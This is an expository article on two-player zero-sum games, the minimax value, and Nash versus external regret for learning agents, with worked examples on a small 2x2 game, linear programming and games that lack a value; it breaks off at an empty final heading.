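# The value of a zero-sum game as the benchmark for a learning agent's regret

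## Zero-sum games, equilibrium strategies and regret

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Chess and rock-paper-scissors are zero-sum games, and so, roughly, is the competition between two firms for a fixed pool of customers. Every such game with finitely many actions has a value, which is the highest average payoff a player can guarantee however well the opponent plays. When a player has to learn a game by playing it repeatedly, researchers often measure how far its winnings fall short of this value, and they call the shortfall regret.

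### The payoff matrix

The simplest way to write down a zero-sum game is as a table of payoffs, called the payoff matrix. One player picks a row and the other simultaneously picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the amount the column player pays the row player. The small game below, called G, comes from *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff, 2025), which uses it to show where standard learning algorithms go wrong.

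| Game G | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

The row player wants large entries and the column player wants small ones. No entry is negative, so the row player never loses anything in G. The game is still zero-sum, because the column player loses exactly what the row player gains.

A table like this can represent even a game with long sequences of moves, such as chess, though the table would be enormous. John von Neumann's *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928), a paper on games of strategy, treats a strategy as a complete plan that fixes in advance what the player will do in every situation that could arise. Each player then chooses one plan without knowing the other's. Von Neumann also removed chance events, such as the deal of the cards, by replacing each result with its expected value, the average weighted by probability. Kjeldsen (2001),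 in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, follows these steps in detail.

### Mixed strategies and best responses

Suppose the row player in G settles on one row and the column player can work out which. The column player answers row 1 with column 2, which gives the row player 0.25, and answers row 2 with column 1, which gives the row player 0. A predictable row player can therefore guarantee at most 0.25. Similarly, a predictable column player gives the row player 0.75 by choosing column 1 and 1 by choosing column 2, so it can hold the payoff to 0.75 at best. Between 0.25 and 0.75, the payoff depends on which player better predicts the other.

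Von Neumann's solution was to have players choose their actions at random. In Kjeldsen's account, a player assigns a probability to each action and then draws an action from an urn filled in those proportions. The probabilities make up a mixed strategy. Because the player draws again every round, an opponent may know the probabilities exactly and still not know the next action.

Write $p$ for the row player's mixed strategy, $q$ for the column player's and $A$ for the payoff matrix. The expected payoff is the average over all the cells of the table, each weighted by the probability that play lands there:

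$$p^\top A q = \sum_i \sum_j p_i A_{ij} q_j .$$

If the column player in G chooses column 1 a quarter of the time and column 2 the rest, the row player earns an average of 0.375 with row 1, 0.75 with row 2, and 0.5625 by mixing the two evenly.

A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against a given opponent strategy. Against the column player just described, the best response is to play row 2 every time. Some single action is always among the best responses, because a mixture earns a weighted average of its actions' payoffs, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Mixing therefore gains nothing against an opponent who never changes strategy, but it is useful when the opponent can respond too. If the row player keeps to the even mixture, the column player's best response is column 1, which lowers the payoff to 0.375.

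If the row player chooses row 1 two thirds of the time, its expected payoff is 2/3 × 0.75 = 0.5 against column 1 and 2/3 × 0.25 + 1/3 × 1 = 0.5 against column 2, so it gets 0.5 on average whatever the column player does. If the column player chooses each column half the time, both rows have an expected payoff of 0.5, so the row player cannot get more than that on average.

### Equilibrium and the value of the game

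Those two strategies, (2/3, 1/3) for the rows and (1/2, 1/2) for the columns, form a Nash equilibrium: each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. In symbols, a pair $(p^*, q^*)$ is an equilibrium when

$$p^\top A q^* \;\le\; p^{*\top} A q^* \;\le\; p^{*\top} A q \qquad \text{for all } p \text{ and } q .$$

The left-hand inequality means that the row player cannot do better against $q^*$ than by playing $p^*$. The right-hand inequality means that the column player cannot lower the payoff against $p^*$ by deviating from $q^*$, so $p^*$ guarantees the row player at least the equilibrium payoff against every $q$. Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, likewise describes the value of the game as the expected reward that equilibrium play guarantees against any opponent.

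*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines equilibrium more broadly, for any number of players with any payoffs, and proves that every finite game has at least one. Many games have several, which causes problems outside the zero-sum case. In one of Nash's examples, each of two players gets 1 if their actions match and loses 10 if they do not. Matching on either action is an equilibrium, but if the players aim at different matches, both lose 10. This problem does not arise in two-player zero-sum games, because any equilibrium strategy of the row player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the column player, and all these pairs have the same expected payoff. The game therefore has a single value to compare a player with, even if that player has many equilibrium strategies.

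There are two natural ways to define that value, and it is not obvious that they agree. Suppose the row player has to announce its mixed strategy before the column player chooses. It should then pick the mixture whose worst case is best, which gives the max-min, $\max_p \min_q p^\top A q$. If the column player has to announce first, the result is the min-max, $\min_q \max_p p^\top A q$. Announcing first can never help, so the max-min is at most the min-max. With single actions instead of mixtures the two differ in G, at 0.25 and 0.75. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that mixed strategies close the gap in every finite two-player zero-sum game:

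$$v = \max_p \min_q \, p^\top A q \;=\; \min_q \max_p \, p^\top A q .$$

This is the minimax theorem, and $v$ is the value of the game. The row player can guarantee an expected payoff of at least $v$, and the column player can keep that payoff to at most $v$. The value of G is 0.5. The value of rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, is 0, and each player's equilibrium strategy is to choose each action with probability 1/3. For larger games, the value is usually computed by linear programming.

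Kjeldsen notes that critics have found von Neumann's solution too defensive, since it is the best a player can do in the worst case. Game G supports this criticism in one respect, because a row player who always plays (2/3, 1/3) earns 0.5 a round against both the strongest and the weakest opponent.

### Nash regret and external regret

The two players now play $T$ rounds, with the row player as the learner. In round $t$, the learner chooses a mixed strategy $p_t$ based on what it has seen so far, and the opponent chooses $q_t$. Zhang and Maiti and colleagues put almost no limits on the opponent, who may know the matrix, the history and even $p_t$, though not the action the learner is about to draw. Regret is what some benchmark would have earned over those rounds minus what the learner earned, so a regret of 10 means little unless the benchmark is known.

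Nash regret takes the value of the game as the benchmark. If $r_t$ is the learner's payoff in round $t$ and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the random draws, then

$$R^{N}_T = T v - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(v - p_t^\top A q_t\big)\Big].$$

The learner's regret is the number of rounds times the value of the game, minus the learner's expected total payoff. It is negative when the learner's expected payoff averages more than the value per round. *Randomised Optimism via Competitive Co-Evolution for Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) gives the same definition, credits it to O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), and treats it as a measure of play against a best-responding opponent.

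External regret takes as its benchmark the best single strategy in hindsight, against the opponent's actual play:

$$R^{E}_T = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{p} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(p^\top A q_t - p_t^\top A q_t\big)\Big].$$

Farina (2024), in the MIT lecture notes *Learning in games*, motivates regret by asking what it means to have learnt a game. A player has perhaps not learnt much if, in hindsight, playing some other strategy throughout would have earned more. External regret considers only switches to the same strategy in every round, while stricter measures also consider changes such as playing paper wherever the player chose rock. A learning rule is called a no-regret algorithm if its external regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does, so that the regret per round shrinks towards zero.

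The same play can score very differently against the two benchmarks. The table shows 100 rounds of G in which the opponent chooses column 1 a quarter of the time and column 2 otherwise.

| Learner's strategy | Expected total payoff | Nash regret | External regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 every round | 37.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Equilibrium strategy (2/3, 1/3) | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Row 2 every round | 75 | −25 | 0 |

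The equilibrium player has no Nash regret, but its external regret is a third of what the best strategy in hindsight would have won. Nash regret never exceeds external regret, because the best strategy in hindsight earns at least as much as the equilibrium strategy would have. If the designer cares only about Nash regret, the learner can settle on (2/3, 1/3) and ignore the opponent's habits. If external regret matters, the learner has to notice the habit and move towards row 2, where it earns nothing whenever the opponent plays column 1.

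### Savage's minimax regret rule

"Minimax regret" is also the name of an older rule from decision theory, which has nothing to do with the value of a game. It applies to a person who must act without knowing the state of the world, such as a health planner choosing between two treatments whose effects are uncertain. The statistician Abraham Wald had studied the maximin rule for such cases, which is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recounts how Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's book in 1951, objected to the pessimism of looking only at the worst state and proposed minimax regret instead. According to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), he called the maximin rule "ultrapessimistic".

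Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, writes the two rules side by side. Let $w(c, s)$ be the welfare that results from action $c$ in state $s$. Then

$$\text{maximin:}\quad \max_c \min_s \, w(c,s), \qquad\qquad \text{minimax regret:}\quad \min_c \max_s \Big[\max_d w(d,s) - w(c,s)\Big].$$

The bracket is Savage's regret, which is the best welfare that any action $d$ could bring in state $s$ minus the welfare that $c$ brings. His rule is to choose the action whose largest regret over the states is smallest. Manski notes that people sometimes confuse the two rules, although they lead to the same choice only in special cases.

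Game G is not one of those cases. Its columns can be read as two states of the world that nobody chooses between. The best possible payoff is 0.75 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. Row 1 has a regret of 0 in state 1 and 0.75 in state 2, and row 2 has the reverse. A mixture that plays row 1 with probability $x$ has a regret of $0.75(1-x)$ in state 1 and $0.75x$ in state 2, so its largest regret is smallest at $x = 1/2$. Savage's rule therefore gives the even mixture, which has a largest regret of 0.375 but guarantees a payoff of only 0.375. The maximin rule gives (2/3, 1/3), which guarantees 0.5 but has a regret of 0.5 in state 2. In rock-paper-scissors, the best reply earns 1 whatever the other side does, so regret is always 1 minus the payoff and the two rules agree.

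Nash regret and Savage's regret subtract the player's payoff from different benchmarks. Nash regret uses the value of the game, $v$, which is constant for a given matrix. A player who knows the matrix and minimizes its largest Nash regret therefore plays a maximin strategy, despite Savage's objections to that rule. Savage's regret uses the best payoff available in whichever state holds. For a single round against a fixed column, it is exactly the external regret. The distinction is a little less clear when the learner does not know the matrix, because the value varies from one possible matrix to another. Keeping Nash regret small across all of them applies something like Savage's idea, with the matrix as the unknown state.

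### An opponent that may be as good as possible

The value of the game is a reasonable benchmark for a learner whose opponent may be as good as possible. Suppose the learner in G mixes its rows evenly, and the opponent sees this and plays column 1 throughout. The learner earns 0.375 a round. In hindsight row 1 would have earned 0.75, but an opponent that good would have switched to column 2 as soon as the learner settled on row 1, leaving the learner with 0.25. By playing (2/3, 1/3), the learner could have guaranteed itself 0.5 a round, which is the value of G and the most it can guarantee. The case for this benchmark is weaker if the opponent is the careless one from the earlier table, against whom any learner could have earned 0.75 a round by playing row 2. A learner seldom knows beforehand which sort of opponent it has, and the choice of benchmark depends a good deal on which sort its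 designer thinks it should prepare for.

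## Computing the value and a strategy that guarantees it

Measuring a learner's Nash regret requires knowing the value of the game. For a game small enough to write down as a table, the calculation that finds the value also gives an equilibrium strategy. Two checks by hand are enough for many small games, and a linear program solves the rest.

### Saddle points

In some games, neither player needs to randomize. *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) gives an example with payoffs (2, 3) in row 1 and (1, 0) in row 2. Row 1 guarantees the row player at least 2, because 2 is the smallest entry in that row. Column 1 holds the row player to at most 2, because 2 is the largest entry in that column. The value is therefore 2, and each player can guarantee it by repeating one action.

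A saddle point is an entry that is the smallest in its row and the largest in its column. One exists exactly when the largest row minimum equals the smallest column maximum, and that number is then the value of the game. In G the row minimums are 0.25 and 0 and the column maximums are 0.75 and 1, so G has no saddle point.

### Equalising payoffs in a 2×2 game

A 2×2 game without a saddle point has an equilibrium in which both players use both of their actions. If row 1 had a higher expected payoff than row 2 against the column player's equilibrium strategy, the row player would gain by shifting probability to row 1, so the two strategies would not be an equilibrium. The column player's mixture must therefore give both rows the same expected payoff, and the row player's mixture must do the same for the two columns.

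Let the row player in G choose row 1 with probability $x$. It earns $0.75x$ against column 1 and $0.25x + (1-x) = 1 - 0.75x$ against column 2. The opponent can pick whichever is lower. As $x$ grows, the first payoff rises and the second falls, so the guarantee is highest where they cross:

$$0.75x = 1 - 0.75x \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \tfrac{2}{3}, \quad \text{with a payoff of } 0.5 \text{ against either column.}$$

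Now let the column player choose column 1 with probability $y$. Row 1 earns $0.25 + 0.5y$ and row 2 earns $1 - y$. These are equal at $y = 1/2$, where both are 0.5, the value of G.

The same algebra works for any 2×2 game without a saddle point. If the rows are $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, then

$$v = \frac{ad - bc}{a - b - c + d}, \qquad x = \frac{d - c}{a - b - c + d}, \qquad y = \frac{d - b}{a - b - c + d}.$$

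The value of G is 0.75/1.5 = 0.5. The formula fails if the game has a saddle point. For the game from Karlin and Peres, it gives a value of 1.5, although row 1 alone guarantees 2, and it gives column 1 an impossible probability of 1.5. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023) state in *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games* that a 2×2 game has a single equilibrium, which is mixed, exactly when both entries on one diagonal exceed both entries on the other. G meets this condition, since 0.75 and 1 are both larger than 0.25 and 0.

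### The linear program

Larger games are harder mainly because some actions may go unused in equilibrium, and one has to know which before equalising payoffs. Sometimes one can rule actions out just by looking at the payoff table. In a game that Karlin and Peres call Plus One, each player writes down a number from 1 to $n$. A player whose number is higher by exactly one wins 1, but a player whose number is higher by two or more loses 2. Choosing 1 does at least as well as choosing 4 or more, whatever the opponent writes, so both players can ignore every number above 3. The equilibrium strategy in the remaining 3×3 game is (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), and the value is 0 because the two players are in the same position.

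Most tables do not shrink so conveniently. A 10×10 game has 1,023 possible sets of used rows and as many sets of used columns, which makes over a million combinations to try. A linear program avoids the search. Linear programming means maximising a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear inequalities, and solvers handle large problems of this kind routinely. von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, writes the row player's problem in a form equivalent to this one:

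$$\max_{p,\,v} \; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i A_{ij} \ge v \;\text{ for every column } j, \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1, \qquad p_i \ge 0 .$$

The unknowns are the row probabilities $p$ and the guaranteed payoff $v$. Each column gives one inequality, requiring $p$ to earn at least $v$ against that column. Mixtures of columns need no extra inequalities, because the payoff against a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs against its columns. For G, the program is to maximise $v$ subject to $0.75p_1 \ge v$ and $0.25p_1 + p_2 \ge v$. The solution is $p = (2/3, 1/3)$ with $v = 0.5$.

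Many textbook methods assume that every unknown is at least zero, but $v$ can be negative in a game that favours the column player. The solver must therefore let $v$ take any sign, or the user can add a constant to every payoff to make the value positive. Von Stengel shows that adding a constant shifts the value by that amount and does not change the equilibrium strategies. Once the value is positive, one can divide the inequalities by $v$ and solve a simpler program, which minimises $y_1 + y_2 + \dots$ subject to the payoff in every column being at least 1. For G this gives $y = (4/3, 2/3)$, with a sum of 2. The value is 1 divided by that sum, or 1/2, and multiplying $y$ by the value gives back the strategy (2/3, 1/3).

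The column player has a corresponding linear program, which minimises the most that any row can earn. The two programs are duals, so their optimal values are equal by the duality theorem of linear programming. This proves the minimax theorem, and the learning algorithms discussed later give another proof. Duality also lets us check a proposed pair of strategies without trusting the solver. We compute the row player's payoff when the row strategy faces its worst column, and again when the best row faces the column strategy. If the two payoffs are equal, both strategies are equilibrium strategies and that payoff is the value.

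When George Dantzig explained his early ideas on linear programming to von Neumann in October 1947, von Neumann replied with a lecture on duality and conjectured that it was equivalent to his own minimax theorem. Deriving duality from the minimax theorem turned out to be harder than the reverse, and von Stengel's paper repairs a gap in Dantzig's standard proof.

### Why the guarantee holds against every opponent

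Let $p^*$ be the strategy that solves the linear program, and suppose the learner plays it in every round. In round $t$ the opponent picks a mixture $q_t$, using whatever it knows about the matrix, the history and $p^*$. The learner draws its row independently of that choice. Given everything that has happened so far, the learner's expected payoff is

$$\sum_j q_t(j) \sum_i p^*_i A_{ij} \;\ge\; \sum_j q_t(j)\, v \;=\; v ,$$

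because every column pays at least $v$ against $p^*$. This is true after any history, so the expected total over $T$ rounds is at least $Tv$ and the Nash regret is never above zero. An opponent that adapts gains nothing from adapting, since the inequality holds for whichever $q_t$ it arrives at.

The guarantee holds only if the opponent cannot see the draw. If it could see each row drawn in G before choosing, it could hold the learner to 0.25 on row 1 and 0 on row 2, and the learner's average would fall from 0.5 to about 0.17. A predictable random-number generator exposes the learner to the same loss.

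The guarantee also applies only to the expected payoff, so the actual payoff still depends on luck. In G, the learner's payoff in a single round has a standard deviation of about 0.35 against either column. After 100 rounds, the total has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 3.5, whatever the opponent does.

### Which mistakes equilibrium play profits from

The strategy (2/3, 1/3) earns only 0.5 a round in G, even against a weak opponent. This changes a little if the column player has a third action that gives the row player 0.9 in both rows.

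| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Expected payoff of (2/3, 1/3) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Column 3 is a mistake for the opponent, because column 1 gives the learner less in both rows. The value is still 0.5 and the row player's equilibrium strategy is still (2/3, 1/3). If the opponent plays column 3 in 10 rounds out of 100, a learner playing this strategy expects to earn 90 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.9 = 54, which is a Nash regret of −4. The learner earns the extra 4 without detecting the mistake or changing its strategy. Playing column 2 in all 100 rounds is also a mistake, since row 2 would earn 1 every time, but the equilibrium strategy earns nothing extra from it.

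A learner that plays an equilibrium strategy can earn more than the value $v$ only when the opponent uses an action that belongs to none of the opponent's equilibrium strategies. Zhou (2026) gives a short argument for this in *Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games*. When both players play equilibrium strategies, the payoff is $v$, which is a weighted average of the payoffs from the opponent's columns. Each column pays the learner at least $v$, so every column with positive weight pays exactly $v$. The opponent therefore loses nothing by playing its equilibrium actions in the wrong proportions against this learner.

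The equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors uses all three actions, so it breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who always plays rock. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) point out in *Best of Both Worlds* that the same is true in every symmetric zero-sum game, meaning one in which the players could swap places, whenever the equilibrium strategy uses every action.

How often an opponent can make a mistake that benefits the row player depends on the game. Zhou proved that in large square games with independent random payoffs drawn from a symmetric distribution, each player uses about half of its actions in equilibrium. With 1,000 actions each, that is about 500, give or take roughly 11. An opponent choosing carelessly from all 1,000 would often pick one that gives the row player more than the value. But the games people play do not have random payoffs, so the result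 is at best a rough guide to them.

### What errors in the payoffs cost

Designers often have to estimate the payoffs, for instance by playing two programs against each other many times. If every estimate is within $e$ of the true payoff, then the value $\hat v$ computed from the estimates is within $e$ of the true value $v$. *Values of Absorbing Recursive Games Express All Real Algebraic Numbers* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) proves this in its preliminaries. Adding $e$ to every payoff raises the value by exactly $e$, so raising each payoff by at most $e$ raises the value by at most $e$. Likewise, lowering each payoff by at most $e$ lowers the value by at most $e$.

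The strategy solved from the estimates, $\hat p$, can lose twice as much. It guarantees $\hat v$ in the estimated game. In the true game any payoff may be lower by $e$, so

$$\text{guarantee of } \hat p \text{ in the true game} \;\ge\; \hat v - e \;\ge\; (v - e) - e \;=\; v - 2e .$$

G shows that the two errors need not go together. Both tables of estimates below are off by 0.05 in every entry.

| Estimated payoffs | Estimated value | Strategy solved from the estimates | What it guarantees in the real G |
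|---|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.30) and (0.05, 1.05) | 0.55 | (2/3, 1/3) | 0.50 |
| (0.80, 0.20) and (0.05, 0.95) | 0.50 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.45 |

In the upper line every estimate is too high. The strategy is right, but the value is too high by the full 0.05, so Nash regret measured against it would be 5 points over 100 rounds even for a perfect player. In the lower line the value is right but the strategy is wrong, and against an opponent that always plays column 1 it earns 0.05 a round less than the value. Neither strategy loses the full $2e$ a round, but a loss that large is possible in a simple game. Suppose the opponent has only one action and the two rows pay 0.5 and 0.6. If both are estimated at 0.55, the rows look equal, and a player who picks row 1 gets 0.1 less than the value.

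In *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) prove a similar bound for games with any number of players. If all players follow an equilibrium of the estimated game, none can gain more than $2e$ in the real game by changing only their own strategy.

Reducing the error takes a lot of data. Maiti and colleagues (2023) show that in an $m \times n$ game it is enough to observe each pair of actions $8\ln(2mn/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ times, if the noise has tails no heavier than those of a standard normal variable. With probability at least $1-\delta$, neither player can then gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating from the equilibrium of the estimated game. For a 2×2 game with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 4,060 observations of each pair, or about 16,000 in all. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number. The method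 also assumes that both players will play every pair of actions that many times, which a real opponent has no reason to do.

Small errors in the payoffs can greatly change the equilibrium strategy, even though they change the value only slightly. Zhou gives a 4×4 game with value 0 in which one payoff is $t$ and its mirror image is $-t$. At $t = 0$, a player can play optimally by choosing its first action with any probability from 1/3 to 2/3 and its second action otherwise. When $t$ is positive but small, the only equilibrium strategy is close to (2/3, 1/3, 0, 0). A player who stayed at (1/3, 2/3, 0, 0) would be far from that strategy but would lose at most $2t/3$ a round, which is under 0.007 when $t = 0.01$. It is therefore safer to judge a strategy by what it guarantees than by how closely its probabilities match a computed equilibrium.

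### Games without a value

The minimax theorem covers games with finitely many actions. A game with infinitely many actions may have no value. Karlin and Peres give an example as an exercise, in which each player names a positive integer and the player with the lower number pays 1 to the other. Whatever mixture the row player announces, the column player can name a number so large that it almost always wins, so the row player can guarantee nothing better than −1. Likewise, the column player cannot hold the row player below 1. The max-min is −1 and the min-max is 1, so the game has no value to use as a benchmark.

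One might blame this on the endless supply of integers, but Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe found in 1957 that the trouble also occurs when both players choose a number between 0 and 1. Aspect and Ewerhart (2026), in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, analyse their game in detail. If the row player chooses $x$ and the column player $y$, the row player's payoff is

$$K(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y < x \text{ or } y > x + \tfrac12, \\ 0 & \text{if } y = x \text{ or } y = x + \tfrac12, \\ -1 & \text{if } x < y < x + \tfrac12 . \end{cases}$$

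The row player can guarantee an expected payoff of at most 1/3, by choosing 0, 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/3 each. The column player can hold the row player's expected payoff to 3/7 but no lower, by choosing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Much depends on which player chooses the number closest to 1/2 while staying below it, and neither can be sure of doing so because there is no largest number below 1/2. Over 100 rounds, the two candidate benchmarks, 1/3 and 3/7, differ by about 9.5 points.

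The natural remedy is to restrict the players to a grid of evenly spaced numbers and solve the linear program. Aspect and Ewerhart worked out the result.

| Grid | Value of the finite game |
|---|---|
| Even number of steps, original payoffs | 2/5 |
| Odd number of steps, original payoffs | 3/7 |
| Odd number of steps, the boundary $y = x + 1/2$ moved slightly in the column player's favour | 1/3 |
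| Odd number of steps, the boundary moved slightly in the row player's favour | 1/2 |

A designer who tried 10, 100 and 1,000 steps would get 0.4 each time and might reasonably conclude that the calculation had converged. But 11, 101 and 1,001 steps would each give 3/7. The last line of the table is above 3/7, although the column player can keep the row player from getting more than 3/7 in the original game.

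Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, widen the definition of a mixed strategy so that a player can put probability "just below 1/2" without putting it on any particular number. With these strategies, every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium. But the Sion–Wolfe game then has one equilibrium that gives the row player a payoff of 0.4 and another that gives it 1/3, depending on which player can get closer to 1/2. Khan and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to expect a single value from every zero-sum game.

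Such cases need sudden jumps in the payoff, since Karlin and Peres prove that a game on the interval from 0 to 1 has a value if the payoff changes continuously with both choices. Even the Sion–Wolfe game, which has no value, gains one if the boundary at $x + 1/2$ moves slightly up or down, as Aspect and Ewerhart show. Proving that a value exists does not always give a way to compute it. According to *On the Equivalence of Zero-Sum Games and Conic Programs* (2023), Kuhn and Tucker asked for a generally applicable method for infinite zero-sum games, and their question has been only partly answered.

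### Games too large for a table

A finite zero-sum game always has a value, but a player may have too many complete plans to list in a payoff matrix. A player with three possible moves in each of 20 situations has $3^{20}$ plans, so the matrix would need about 3.5 billion rows.

A common shortcut is to tabulate only a few plans. Tuyls and colleagues describe poker tables whose actions are styles of play, such as "aggressive", "tight" and "passive", and apply the method to different versions of the Go program AlphaGo. The payoffs come from recorded or simulated matches. Solving such a table gives the value of the small game, which can differ from the value of the full game by more than any sampling error. In G, a table that left out row 2 would have a value of 0.25, and a table that left out column 1 would have a value of 1. Leaving out row plans can only lower the value and leaving out column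 plans can only raise it, so the error could go either way if both kinds are missing. For games as large as poker and Go, one can usually only bracket the value between the payoff that a known row strategy guarantees and the most that a known column strategy can lose.

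## What it is worth to know the opponent's strategy

The value of a zero-sum game is the amount a player can guarantee, and also the most it can earn when it knows the opponent's strategy exactly, if that strategy is optimal. In their 1944 book on the theory of games, von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern approached the value by asking how much a player gains by finding out the opponent's strategy, and how much it loses when the opponent finds out the player's.

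### Two imaginary games

In the real game, both players choose at the same time. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared it with two imaginary versions. In the minorant game, the row player chooses first and the column player sees that choice before replying. In the majorant game, the order is reversed. Moving first cannot help, so the value of the real game must lie between the values of these two versions. The difference between those two values is the advantage of knowing the opponent's choice over having one's own choice known.

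If the players in G must pick single actions, the row player gets 0.25 in the minorant game and 0.75 in the majorant game, so the gap is 0.5. A betting game that Karlin and Peres call Pick-a-Hand also has a gap. One player hides either one coin in the left hand or two coins in the right, and the other picks a hand and keeps what is in it. A chooser who has to announce a hand first gets nothing, since the hider uses the other one. A chooser who can see the hiding gets 1, since the hider then hides the single coin. If neither player sees the other's choice, the game is worth 2/3 to the chooser.

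Von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed that players protect themselves against being found out by choosing irregularly. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, a sensible player facing a reasonably bright opponent tries to hide its own intentions rather than guess the opponent's. If the two imaginary games are played again with mixed strategies, the player who goes first reveals its probabilities but not the action it will draw. The row player gets the max-min if it goes first and the min-max if it goes second. These are equal by the minimax theorem, so the gap, which was 0.5 in G with single actions, is now zero.

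Kosoy's master's thesis on learning under uncertainty, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), gives a modern statement of the same interpretation. The highest expected reward a player can guarantee is the same whether or not it knows its opponent's strategy, if an adversary chose that strategy.

By the minimax theorem, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player the value of the game even if the opponent discovers it, and no other strategy does. If the column player in G plays (1/2, 1/2), every strategy earns the row player 0.5, so the row player has no reason to prefer (2/3, 1/3) unless its mixture might be discovered. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the column player has discovered its mixture and will reply in the most damaging way. The even mixture earns only 0.375 against that reply, so it averages 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.4875, while (2/3, 1/3) still earns 0.5. However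 small the chance of discovery, (2/3, 1/3) is the only best choice. Reny and Robson, in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, generalize this idea in a model where each player privately estimates how likely the opponent is to discover its mixture. Outside exceptional cases, the model has equilibria close to those of the original two-player game.

### Knowing the mixture

Suppose the row player knows the column player's mixture $q$ and can rely on it not to change. It can then play a best response. Its knowledge is worth the difference between what the best response earns and what it could have guaranteed without knowing anything about the opponent:

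$$W(q) = \max_p \, p^\top A q \; - \; v .$$

For G the calculation takes one line per mixture.

| Column player's mixture | Row 1 earns | Row 2 earns | Best response earns | Worth of knowing the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| (1, 0) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

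If the column player uses the optimal mixture, the row player gains nothing from knowing it, because both rows earn 0.5 against it. If the column player instead uses (0.8, 0.2), an informed row player can earn 0.65 by always choosing row 1. The column player loses twice as much by erring towards column 2 as by erring equally far towards column 1, because row 2's payoff rises twice as fast with a shift towards column 2 as row 1's does with a shift towards column 1.

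$W(q)$ is never negative. By the min-max definition, $v$ is the smallest value of $\max_p p^\top A q$ over all $q$, so the best response to any particular $q$ earns at least $v$. It earns exactly $v$ only when $q$ attains that minimum, that is, when $q$ is an equilibrium strategy for the column player. Knowing $q$ is therefore worth something exactly when $q$ is not an equilibrium strategy.

The formula compares the best response's payoff with the guarantee, but an equilibrium player can receive more than the guarantee. In the version of G with a third column paying 0.9 in both rows, $W(q) = 0.4$ against an opponent who always plays column 3. The equilibrium strategy (2/3, 1/3) already earns 0.9 against that opponent, so knowing the opponent's strategy would not increase the player's payoff.

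The formula also applies only if the opponent keeps the same mixture after the row player starts to exploit it. Karlin and Peres give an example in which a player reveals what it knows by using it. A fair coin decides which of two payoff tables applies. Only the row player learns the result, but it must move first, in the open. If it always takes the better row in the table that applies, the column player can tell which table it is and hold the row player to an average of 1.5. The row player would earn 2.5 by ignoring the coin and always playing the same row. Karlin and Peres compare this with the Allies' position after they broke the German Enigma code, when acting on a decoded message might have led the Germans to change the code. The row player in their game knows the payoffs rather than the opponent's mixture, but a player who suddenly switches to row 1 every round in G reveals its discovery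 just as plainly.

### Seeing the action itself

Knowing the opponent's mixture is much less useful than knowing the action drawn from it. The row player in G can guarantee a payoff of 0.75 if it always sees the column before choosing, whereas it can guarantee only 0.25 if the column player always sees the row first. These are the payoffs of the imaginary games with single actions, and the gap remains even when players mix.

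An opponent who does not realise that the row player can see its actions loses even more. If it keeps mixing its columns evenly, the row player answers column 1 with row 1 and column 2 with row 2, and earns (0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.875 a round. Seeing each draw is therefore worth 0.375 a round to the row player, whereas knowing only the mixture is worth nothing because the mixture is optimal.

An opponent who uses the right proportions but in a pattern falls between these cases. Suppose the column player chooses each column half the time overall but switches columns after 60% of rounds. A row player who knows this faces the mixture (0.4, 0.6) after column 1 and (0.6, 0.4) after column 2. Playing row 2 after column 1 earns 0.6 on average, and playing row 1 after column 2 earns 0.55. The overall average is 0.575 a round, which is 0.075 more than the value of the game. To leave nothing to exploit, an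 opponent must therefore use the right proportions and also choose independently each round.

### The value as a regret baseline

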